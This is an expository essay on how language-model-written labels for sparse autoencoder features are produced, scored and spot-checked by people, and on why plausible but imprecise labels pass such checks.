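# Human spot-checks of machine-written feature labels: what they show and whether they can ground trust

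## How machine-written labels are made, and where people come in

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of the pattern that one small part of a neural network responds to. Language models now write most of these labels for the features of other language models, and further models grade them. This work is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Much of that research reaches other people through labels. An auditor looking for a model's features "about deception", for example, searches through labels. In a large collection, no person has read more than a small share of the labels, so people do spot-checks, in which they review a sample and infer something about the rest.

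### Features, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and reworks that list layer by layer until it can produce the next token. The list at a given layer and token is the model's internal state at that point. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, calls all of these numbers "activations". In work on labels, "activation" usually means only the number that measures how strongly one feature fires on a given input.

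Researchers need features because the raw numbers inside a model are hard to interpret. A neuron, the basic unit of the network, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than its internal state has separate places for, so the concepts overlap. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers, and a feature is a direction that researchers have isolated.

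Their main tool for isolating features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few active features out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. From an internal state x, the first half of the SAE computes an activation for every feature i:

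f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

The second half adds the features back together, each in proportion to its activation, where d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i and c is a constant:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖. The first term penalises differences between x and its reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

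One of the resulting features has its strongest activations almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions, and we would expect its activation to be zero on a soup recipe. But nothing in the formula refers to bridges, or to meaning of any sort. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards an SAE for reconstruction, whether or not anyone can read its features. A person or machine chooses the name "Golden Gate Bridge" afterwards by looking at the texts.

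A researcher can inspect a handful of features by hand. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which still leaves roughly 12 million to label.

### From text to label

The automated method dates from 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 explain each of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and then score its own explanations. Most scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. OpenAI also warned that these explanations describe correlations, so even a high-scoring one might fail on unfamiliar text.

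Researchers then applied the method to SAE features, which turned out to be easier to describe than neurons. The pipeline in Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, is representative. The team first ran a model over 10 million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature fired. Some features drop out at this stage. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9b, an open model from Google, an average of 15 percent per layer never fired on that text, and 30 percent fired no more than 200 times.

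A language model, called the explainer, then writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70b, an open model from Meta. For each feature, they gave it 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed underneath. They prompted it to write a short description of what the snippets have in common. They did not include any snippets on which the feature is inactive.

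The label depends a lot on which 40 snippets the explainer is given. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations produced a wider label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider label scored 0.93 on one of the tests described below, against 0.74 for the narrower one. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better. They produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the mixed sample produced a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. A reader who has only the label can't tell which kind of sample produced it.

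### How the scorer tests a label

In the last step, a language model called the scorer grades the label by using it to predict where the feature fires. Recall and precision describe how accurate these predictions are. Recall is how often an input fits the label when the feature fires, and precision is how often the feature fires when an input fits the label.

EleutherAI, the open research group behind the pipeline, illustrates both with a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains "stop" 1,000 times, 60 of them after "don't" and 40 after "won't". The label "the word stop" covers all 100 firings, so its recall is perfect, but the feature fires on only 100 of the 1,000 inputs that match the label, a precision of 10 percent. The label "stop after don't" has perfect precision but a recall of 60 percent. Either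 label would look reasonable to someone glancing at a few examples.

Three automated tests are in wide use.

In **simulation**, the scorer reads the label and a text and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activations. Researchers have mostly run it on texts where the feature fires. This favours recall, so a scorer that marks every "stop" can still do well even if the feature fires on only some uses of the word.

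In **detection**, the scorer reads the label and a few whole snippets, only some of which make the feature fire, and predicts whether each one does. It does not have to find the token responsible.

In **fuzzing**, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the label describes the marked tokens. The researchers deliberately misplace some of the marks.

Detection and fuzzing are scored by accuracy, and guessing gets about 0.5. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 9b, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51. With the typical label, about three in four calls are therefore correct, which is well above chance but far too few for the label to define the feature.

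The tests also disagree, so a score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label is about web addresses with query parameters. The label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because fuzzing only required the scorer to tell marked links from marked non-links, while simulation required it to find the exact part of the address on which the feature fires.

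All three tests check labels against a feature's inputs. Some features are easier to explain by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that pushes the model towards words connected with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. For such features they propose a separate test, which intervenes on the feature and measures whether the change in the model's output makes the label easier to predict. A low score on detection or fuzzing can therefore mean that the label is bad, or that it describes the feature's inputs when its effect on output would explain it better.

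### What labelling costs

Paulo and colleagues put the price of writing labels for one million features at $200. Testing them costs far more. With 100 snippets per feature, they estimated the following prices for every 100,000 features:

| Test | Llama 70b as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
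| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At the cheaper rates, checking a million labels with both detection and fuzzing costs about $12,600, about sixty times as much as writing them, even though no person takes part in the checking. Using fewer snippets per feature lowers the cost proportionally but gives a rougher score. These prices are from 2024 and 2025 and will have changed since.

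People work far more slowly than machines. At one minute per label, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to read a million labels once, and a minute is little time to compare a label with examples. EleutherAI calls the problem intractable for human labelers, and no published project seems to have tried it.

### Descriptions without a fixed list of features

Some methods from 2026 drop parts of this pipeline, but that doesn't necessarily make checking easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two modified copies of the model under study. The first reads a single internal state and writes a few short passages about it. The second reconstructs the state from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The method has no fixed set of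 features, so a person can't sample a single list of labels once and for all, and each token of each transcript can have its own description.

These descriptions also contain more to check. Some of their claims are about the input, for instance that the text names a certain Korean king, and a person can check those against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims were false at a substantial rate, and that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Other claims are about the model itself, for instance that it suspects it is being tested, and there is no text to check those against.

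Šekrst and Geld trace the difficulty to the training criterion. Rebuilding an internal state only requires a description that identifies it, so the description can still be wrong about what the state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. In a description of a model about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and converted the edit into a change in the model's internal state. This altered the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but answer that it shows only that the words pick out a state with effects, not that the description of its role is true. Their reply seems fair. The experiment tested the description by intervening on the model, without using the reconstruction score.

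In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that auditors commonly use these tools on models before release, although the descriptions often contain significant hallucinations. Late in training, they used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which suggests that a model trained this way can learn to avoid errors by claiming less.

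Another approach labels features without the examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model and train that model to produce the label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of machine-written labels, after a language model has filtered them for quality. Another language-model judge then decides whether each new label agrees with the one in the collection. In the best configuration, the labels agreed for 52 to 81 percent of features, depending on the test set. Meng and colleagues say that this agreement does not establish correctness and that their system may inherit errors from its training labels. Anyone vouching for one of its labels would also have to consider the older labels, the filter and the judge.

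### The trust regress

Put in order, the reasons for believing a label run as follows.

1. A feature's activations are recorded numbers. To learn what they track, people rely on the label.
2. The explainer wrote the label from a few dozen snippets. The reason to believe it is that the scorer gave it a high score.
3. The scorer is a language model too. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, observe that a high simulation score may reflect a good label or merely the scorer's own skill at matching patterns.
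4. The reason to believe the scorer is that its verdicts agree with something else, such as a second scorer, a different test or a human judgment.
5. That further check needs a reason of its own, and the question from step 3 returns.

When one model checks another's labels, the checker also has to be trusted. This trust regress is limited in simulation, detection and fuzzing, because researchers compare the scorer's answers with recorded activations, and a very bad label will usually fail. The check is weaker in Meng and colleagues' evaluation, where the judge compares one machine-written label with another without using recorded activations.

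People can enter the chain at two steps. At step 2, they can judge a label by reading it beside some of the snippets and deciding whether it fits. Feldhus and Kopf list studies in which people rated machine-written descriptions for correctness, readability or plausibility. At step 4, people can judge the scorer by grading a sample themselves and comparing their grades with the scorer's. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well texts fitted their labels, and report that they manually checked "a number of examples".

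The two roles place different demands on a small sample. In the first, the human verdicts are direct evidence only about the labels that somebody read, and conclusions about the unread ones are inferences. In the second, people use a few hundred verdicts to justify trusting a scorer that goes on to grade millions of labels alone. In both roles, the hope is that people can rely on the human check without a further check of the same kind behind it. Philosophers have long asked whether chains of justification have such an end. Whether a person's verdict on a feature label, or on a scorer, can end the chain is a narrower question and partly a matter of evidence.

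## What raters are shown and what they are asked

Researchers who set up a human check choose which features to sample and which examples of each feature the rater reads. They also decide whether the rater sees the machine-written label, what question to ask, what scale the rater answers on, and how to combine the answers into one figure, such as an average or a percentage. These choices differ so much that two studies can both report that people found most features "interpretable" when they measured different things.

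### A recognisable pattern and a correct label

Raters can be asked whether a feature has any pattern they can recognise, or whether a particular label describes that pattern correctly. The answers can differ, because a feature with a clear pattern can still have a wrong label.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper about training a model to write better labels, describes a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. The older label in the paper's comparison was about third-person singular verbs. "Hates" is such a verb, so someone who checked the label against a few snippets might well accept it, but texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature. In a second case, the label on Neuronpedia was about web development instructions, while the feature responded to the programming language Dart. Texts written from that label produced no activation at all. Both cases come from a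 paper promoting its own labels, so they are evidence that such mistakes happen, but not of how often.

An explainer will usually write a label even when the snippets have nothing in common, in which case no label can be right. A rater may therefore reject a label because it misses the pattern or because the feature has no pattern to describe. To find out which, researchers have to ask raters whether the snippets share a pattern as well as whether the label fits.

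Some studies combine scoring a feature's pattern with naming the feature. In *Breaking the Block* (2025), a paper on training SAEs for chat models, a language model does both in response to one prompt. It reads the feature's tokens and activations, scores the pattern from 1 ("No discernible pattern") to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions), and then names the feature. The score applies only to the pattern, and nothing in the prompt tests the name. But a reader who sees a 5 next to "Mathematical Problem Explanation" in the output could easily take it as a grade for the name.

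### Ratings of the pattern

The main human ratings of SAE features date from 2023 and 2024. Raters were asked about the pattern in each feature, and they had to interpret it themselves without seeing a machine-written label.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested whether SAE features are easier to understand than neurons, using a very small one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They wrote that they did not have "any metric we trust more than human judgment", so one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random set of features and neurons. He did this blind, which matters because the team had an obvious interest in the features doing better.

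For each feature or neuron, Jermyn first formed an interpretation. He used the texts on which it fired and the words that it made the model more likely to produce next. He then gave points as follows:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens that activate the feature strongly | 0–5 |
| Fit with the words that the feature makes more likely | 0–3 |
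| If some of those words did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the fourth item applies only when the third falls short of full marks.

Many neurons seem to have one meaning in their strongest examples but turn out to have several when a person reads the weaker ones, so Bricken and colleagues divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from across them, and scored each interval separately against the overall interpretation. This took a lot of work, and the sample was small, at 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The interpretations also fitted intervals with higher activations better than those with lower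 ones.

The gap between 12 and 0 is hard to dismiss, but the median of 12 leaves out some features. Of the SAE's 4,096 features, the team had already set aside 168 that never fired and 292 that fired extremely rarely. They remark elsewhere that almost none of the very rare features seem interpretable, so excluding them favours a higher median. The total score can also hide vagueness. The team considered features "quite interpretable" above a score of about 8, but an interpretation that is confident and fits everything could reach 11 without being at all specific. One person, who had helped write the rubric, gave all the scores.

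Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used more raters for a narrower purpose, which was to compare features from their new kind of SAE, the Gated SAE, with those from a standard one. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, both open language models. The features came in random order, and the raters did not know which SAE, layer or part of the network each one belonged to. Because of a debugging problem, though, the raters judged the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which part of the network those came from.

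The rater had to decide whether the feature's behaviour had an explanation, "in particular for its highest activating examples", and write down the explanation if there was one. The rater then answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether the feature was interpretable. This question is more lenient than the one in the 2023 rubric, since a rater can answer Yes based on a feature's strongest examples even if its weaker ones show no clear pattern.

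Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2. They paired each Gated feature with a standard feature from the same place in the same model that the same rater had judged. The Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. They concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to standard ones, but did not claim that they were better.

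Pairing suits that comparison because a lenient rater gives higher marks to both features in a pair, and most of the leniency cancels out. It does not cancel out in the overall percentage of Yes answers, so the study's design does not support using that percentage to estimate what share of all features is interpretable. Each feature also had only one rater, so the study cannot measure inter-rater agreement.

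Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replaced the three answers with a scale from 0 to 100. They worked with Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They call their raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. The raters saw the tokens with the highest activations and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the feature off. Below these were example texts, shaded by activation. The raters wrote a description of the feature and then rated how interpretable it was and how complex its meaning was. The average interpretability ratings were:

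| How Marks and colleagues chose what to rate | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with most influence on making verbs agree with their subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with most influence on guessing professions from biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The right-hand column shows how much the choice of features affects the average rating. With the same scale and display, the average was 52.8 for random features and 81.5 for features that mattered to one task. Quoting only the second number would give a much too favourable picture of the SAE as a whole. The 52.8 is hard to interpret on its own because the scale doesn't define a rating of 50. The 20-point gap between random features and random neurons is more informative.

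Marks and colleagues also noticed that raters tended to describe a feature by topic, as in "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A rater who makes this mistake can give a feature a high score while describing it wrongly. The average on the 0–100 scale would not reveal the mistake, because it measures only how interpretable the feature seemed.

### Ratings of the label

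Researchers studying image-recognition networks showed raters labels to judge before the SAE studies did. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) labelled neurons automatically by comparing the images that activate a neuron with a large set of candidate words. They then evaluated the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons and found that 65.5 percent were a good match on average. A description can fail to match because the method produced a poor label or because the neuron represents no clear concept, and Oikarinen and Weng observe that not every neuron represents one. They also offer a crowdsourced user study as further support for the method.

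In a smaller comparison with other labelling methods, they placed each description beside the neuron's five most activating images and sorted it into one of three groups: it matched the images, it matched but was too generic, or it did not match. They call this sorting subjective, but the middle group is useful. If a neuron responds to spotted dogs and its label is "animal", a rater who can only answer yes or no has to mark the label as simply right or wrong.

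Oikarinen and Weng could check the labels of some neurons without human judgement. Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for a known class, such as "sea lion", so they compared the machine-written label with the class name. They point out that this tests the label against the neuron's real function, whereas human evaluations usually cover only a few top-activating images. The method does not work for SAE features because they have no known class names.

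Anthropic's 2024 rubric also concerns labels. It looks like a scale for human raters, but a language model applied it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a feature's description and text on which the feature fired, with the firing tokens highlighted, and asked for a grade:

- **0**: the description has nothing to do with the text.
- **1**: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted part.
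- **2**: it is loosely related to the highlighted part, or related to the text close by.
- **3**: it cleanly identifies the highlighted part.

Claude graded roughly 1,000 activations for each feature. For the four features presented in detail, the strongest activations consistently received high grades, and the grades fell as the activations got weaker. Templeton and colleagues picked these four because they were straightforward to interpret, and they say that the four do not represent the SAE as a whole. Humans only did the manual check of some examples mentioned earlier, so it is a mistake to cite Claude's grades as human ratings.

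The rubric is also applied only to texts on which the feature fires, so the grades reflect recall. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found precision harder to measure.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) later used the same four levels in the other direction. It took a feature with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms", selected sentences to fit each level, and measured the feature's activation on them. Both the average and the maximum activation rose from each level to the next. This method starts from the label and tests whether the feature activates accordingly, so it can expose a label that is too broad, but only for the kinds of sentence that somebody thought to include.

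### Choosing instead of rating

Vision researchers also use a design that needs no label or rating scale. In a typical forced-choice task, the rater sees one group of images that activate a unit strongly and another group that hardly activate it. The rater then picks which of two new images activates the unit more. The recorded activations determine the correct answer, and random guessing is right 50 percent of the time on average.

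The forced-choice task avoids a weakness of all the rating scales above, which depend on how well raters believe they have understood something. Overconfidence doesn't improve a rater's score. The task also allows for patterns that people can recognise but would struggle to describe, such as a certain texture. Its difficulty depends heavily on the new images. If one resembles the first group and the other is unrelated to it, almost anyone will choose correctly, even with only a rough idea of the pattern, but raters need a much more exact idea when the two images are similar.

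The rater never sees a label, so a high score is evidence that the unit has a pattern people can pick up, not that any label for it is correct. The intruder test applies a similar idea to language-model features by asking a rater to find the snippet that does not belong with the others.

### One feature under three tasks

An invented example shows how far the verdicts can differ. Suppose a feature fires only on oven temperatures, such as the "180" in "bake at 180 degrees", and the explainer has labelled it "cooking instructions".

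The first rater gets the question from the Gated SAE study. She reads the feature's strongest examples without seeing the machine-written label, writes "oven temperatures" and answers Yes. She is right about the feature, but her answer doesn't support the label, because she would have answered Yes even if the label had been "football scores".

The second rater uses the 2024 rubric and sees the label beside snippets with the temperatures highlighted. Every snippet comes from a recipe, so the label is clearly related to the text, but it isn't specific to the temperatures. A grade of 2 seems about right, though a more generous rater might argue that an oven temperature is a cooking instruction and give a 3.

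The third rater does a forced-choice task adapted to text. She sees some snippets that activate the feature and some that do not, then chooses which of two new sentences activates it: "roast at 200 degrees for an hour" or "chop two onions and fry them gently". She easily picks the first, and over 20 similar pairs she might get all 20 right. If the researchers gave her only the label instead of the snippets, she would have to guess, because both sentences are cooking instructions, and we would expect about 10 correct answers out of 20.

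For one feature and one label, careful raters produced a Yes, a 2 or a 3, a perfect score, and a score no better than chance. The Yes and the perfect score are about the feature, while the other two results are about the label. The label results differ because the rater who gave a 2 or a 3 only had to recognise a connection between the label and text on which the feature fires, while the rater who scored at chance had to use the label to predict where it fires. The prediction task is closer to what matters for an auditor who finds features by searching their labels, because the auditor starts with the label and needs to know what the feature will do.

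### What practice is now

People supplied the main score in studies by Bricken and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and Marks and colleagues, but few recent studies work this way. Language models now do most of the rating. For example, one of the scores on Neuronpedia comes from fuzzing, with snippets drawn from different parts of the feature's activation range. No person takes part, but the examples are better spread across that range than those the raters in the Gated SAE study were asked to concentrate on.

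People now more often check the model that does the rating. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) compares a new kind of SAE with several existing ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores 100 random features for each method, using the contexts in which each feature fires most strongly. The researchers then compare its scores with those of human annotators.

Sampling features at random avoids hand-picking, but the choice of examples still matters when a model does the scoring. If the annotators read the same top-activating contexts as GPT-4o, both can miss what the feature does at lower activations, even if they agree perfectly.

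## Why plausible but imprecise labels pass

A careful rater can still approve a bad label, because the examples may contain no evidence against it. Most human checks use the texts on which a feature fires most strongly. A rater can tell whether the label fits those texts, but not how many other texts it would fit or what the feature does when it fires weakly.

### What the strongest examples can measure

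Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put the usual procedure into a formula. Let A be the inputs on which a unit is highly active, and L the inputs that fit the label according to the raters. Researchers show the raters only the inputs in A and count how many fit:

score = |A ∩ L| / |A|

This measures recall on the strongest inputs. Inputs outside A don't enter the formula, so a label's score would stay the same even if the label also fit a million texts on which the unit never fires. Oikarinen and Weng's earlier study of image-recognition networks is on the 2025 paper's list of work that measured roughly this kind of recall.

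An invented feature shows how much the score can hide. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 passages, of which 1,000 are about coffee, and the feature fires on exactly those 1,000. The rater sees the 20 strongest, which all happen to be set in coffee shops. Three labels are on offer:

| Label | Passages it fits | Fit on the 20 strongest | Recall over all firings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee" | 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% |
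| "drinks" | 20,000 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 5% |
| "coffee shops" | 150 | 20 of 20 | 15% | 100% |

The rater has to give all three the same perfect mark. Yet using "drinks" to predict where the feature fires would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and using "coffee shops" would miss 850 of the 1,000 firings. The second error is a failure of recall, which the check was supposed to measure, but the rater misses it because the 20 passages used to measure recall don't resemble the other 980.

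Other measures do separate such labels. Oikarinen and colleagues use the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures of animals, three of which show a dog or a cat. The label "animal" gets perfect recall, and "dog" gets perfect precision. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs in both A and L by the number in at least one of them. In the coffee example, "drinks" scores 0.05 on this measure and "coffee shops" scores 0.15.

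They developed two sanity checks from the pet example for any measure of label quality. One makes a correct label too narrow by removing half of its matches at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding matches. The score should fall in both cases. Five of 18 measures passed both checks, and recall failed the one with added matches. The five that passed all need verdicts on inputs where the unit is inactive, which raters in the usual procedure never see. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a crowdsourced check that estimates fit across all inputs.

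The explainer often writes a label from the same narrow range of texts that the rater later checks it against. In one experiment in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of labelling pipelines, the explainer got ten of the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly. A label written this way will usually fit the strongest texts, so a rater who compares it with those texts is mostly repeating the explainer's work.

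### Labels that are too broad

Adding randomly chosen texts on which the feature does not fire does little to show that a label like "drinks" is too broad. In the coffee example, 19,000 of the 999,000 inactive passages (1.9 percent) are about other drinks. A rater who reads 20 random inactive passages has a 68 percent chance of seeing none about drinks, and so no reason to object to the label. The automated detection test has the same weakness. If half its passages make the feature fire and the other half are random inactive ones, a scorer that applies "drinks" perfectly would classify about 99 percent of the passages correctly.

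Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the scores GPT-4 gave its own labels for GPT-2's neurons can fail to reveal when a label is too broad. They report that each score came from ten texts, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. If a label wrongly covers something rare in ordinary text, five random texts will hardly ever include it.

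They then measured the accuracy of high-scoring labels on a random sample of 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, and the team recorded whether the neuron fired. They also collected texts on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

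Among these 300 labels, the original score also did not help identify the better ones. Its correlation with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was −0.1. The exact figures are specific to neurons and 2023 models, so they can't be assumed to hold for SAE features. But any test that relies on strong examples and random negatives has the same weakness.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, an automated evaluation method, split the question of whether a label is good into four tests. A language model does the work in each:

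| Test | What the evaluating model does | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Writes new texts from the label, to compare their activations with those on ordinary texts | The label is too imprecise to predict firing, or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Rates ordinary texts for the labelled concept, to compare activations with and without it | The concept makes little difference to activation |
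| Purity | Uses the same ratings to see whether strong activations come only from the concept | The feature also fires on other things |
| Faithfulness | Rates what the model writes when researchers change the feature's activation | The feature does not push the output towards the concept |

One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its label was just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the ordinary texts that activated the feature did contain the word. It scored low on clarity because texts written from the label did not activate the feature. A person reading the strongest examples would also find that the label fits, since every one contains "belt". Revealing the error takes a text that uses the word in another sense, such as a sentence about a leather belt.

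A better check therefore uses near misses, which are texts that resemble the firing ones but leave the feature inactive. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) say that machine-written labels tend to be too broad. They select inactive sentences by their similarity to active ones, and report that these near misses are more effective at exposing bad labels. Given 20 passages about tea, wine and juice instead of 20 random ones, the rater in the coffee example would see that "drinks" fits all 20 even though the feature is inactive on them.

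However, near misses test only the boundary they lie on. Passages about wine would show that the label "drinks" is too broad, but it would take passages about tea to show the same for "hot drinks". Whoever chooses the passages therefore has to guess how the label might be wrong.

### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

The label "coffee shops" has the opposite fault, which labels for real features can also have. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature of Llama 3.1 8B labeled "references to coffee", different from the coffee feature described earlier. It fires on the letters "coff", and so on coffins as well. When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used related words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Similarly, a feature with a label about Morocco also fired on "morsel"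 and "morals".

"Coffee" is presumably far more common than "coffin" in the texts the explainer worked from, so a rater who read a few of them would see only "coffee", and the label would fit every text. A rater who thought to check "coffin" would easily find the problem, but nothing in sentences about coffee suggests doing so.

In a more extreme case from the same study, a feature labeled as being about climate change and its impacts was active on over 96 percent of tokens. Few of those tokens can have been related to the climate, so the label's recall over all firings must be tiny, however well it fits the examples the explainer used to write it. All these cases are hand-picked, and the study was not designed to estimate how common they are.

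The same objection applies to the best-known SAE feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post from 2024, argues that the Golden Gate Bridge label describes the feature only at very high activations, which make up less than 10 percent of its firings. The author read this figure off a graph by eye, so it is a rough estimate. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate in extreme cases but misleading about the usual ones.

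One reply to the post argues for weighting each firing by its size instead of counting all firings equally, because strong activations affect the model more than weak ones. This makes sense if the label is meant to explain what the feature contributes to the model. It makes less sense if someone wants to use the feature as an alarm, for instance to stop a model whenever its "code error" feature fires. Most of the alarms could then come from weak activations that have nothing to do with errors. Someone could set a higher threshold, but would then miss some real errors.

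To catch this kind of fault, raters need to see weak activations as well as strong ones. If the 20 passages in the coffee example were a random sample of all 1,000 firings, "coffee shops" would fit about three of them. "Drinks" would still fit all 20, so raters need to see near misses too.

How researchers sample weak activations also affects the result. When they sample from equal activation intervals, as Bricken and colleagues did, the top intervals may contain only a tiny share of the firings, so a label that fits half of the displayed texts could fit far fewer than half of all firings. The forum post suggests printing each interval's share of firings beside it so raters can see the difference.

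Labels with high automated scores can have this fault too. Puri and colleagues examined labels with high simulation scores for neurons in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and many had low purity. When they kept only the 10 percent of neurons with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness improved slightly, but purity got worse.

### Gaps in the feature itself

Sometimes a label correctly describes every text on which the feature fires, but the feature fails to fire on many other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fires and had it write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. This is close to the precision that a perfect label for the feature would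 have.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for the small Gemma 2 2B model. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (about 2 percent) on a fifth or fewer. Other researchers have cited the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which its figures do not support. The percentages apply only to features that passed the study's filters. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were left after the team removed those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened.

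A feature could fail to fire on the new texts because the language model wrote bad ones. To rule this out, Tian and colleagues had people compare single texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. The raters called 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, nearly the same as the 83 percent for texts on which the feature did fire. Raters could not have discovered that a feature misses such texts by reading its firing examples, however many they read.

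In an early version of the method, Tian and colleagues also gave the writing model the feature's automated label. Its texts were then less likely to activate the feature, and the team had the impression that some labels were too general. This observation was informal, but we would expect it if labels like "drinks" and "belt" are common.

One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. Both should fire on a text about algebra. But training penalises activations, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by building the mathematics direction into the algebra feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The "mathematics" feature then fires on geometry and calculus but not on algebra. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this with features for the first letter of a word, and found more absorption in SAEs that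 had more features or allowed fewer to be active at once.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents software that shows experts pairs of features with similar directions side by side. One expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The feature next to it fired on "state", which seemed to be the only "sta" word the first feature left out, an exception with no basis in meaning. The paper reports that both labels were faithful. The SAE had divided the words badly between the two features, and the expert noticed this only by reading them together.

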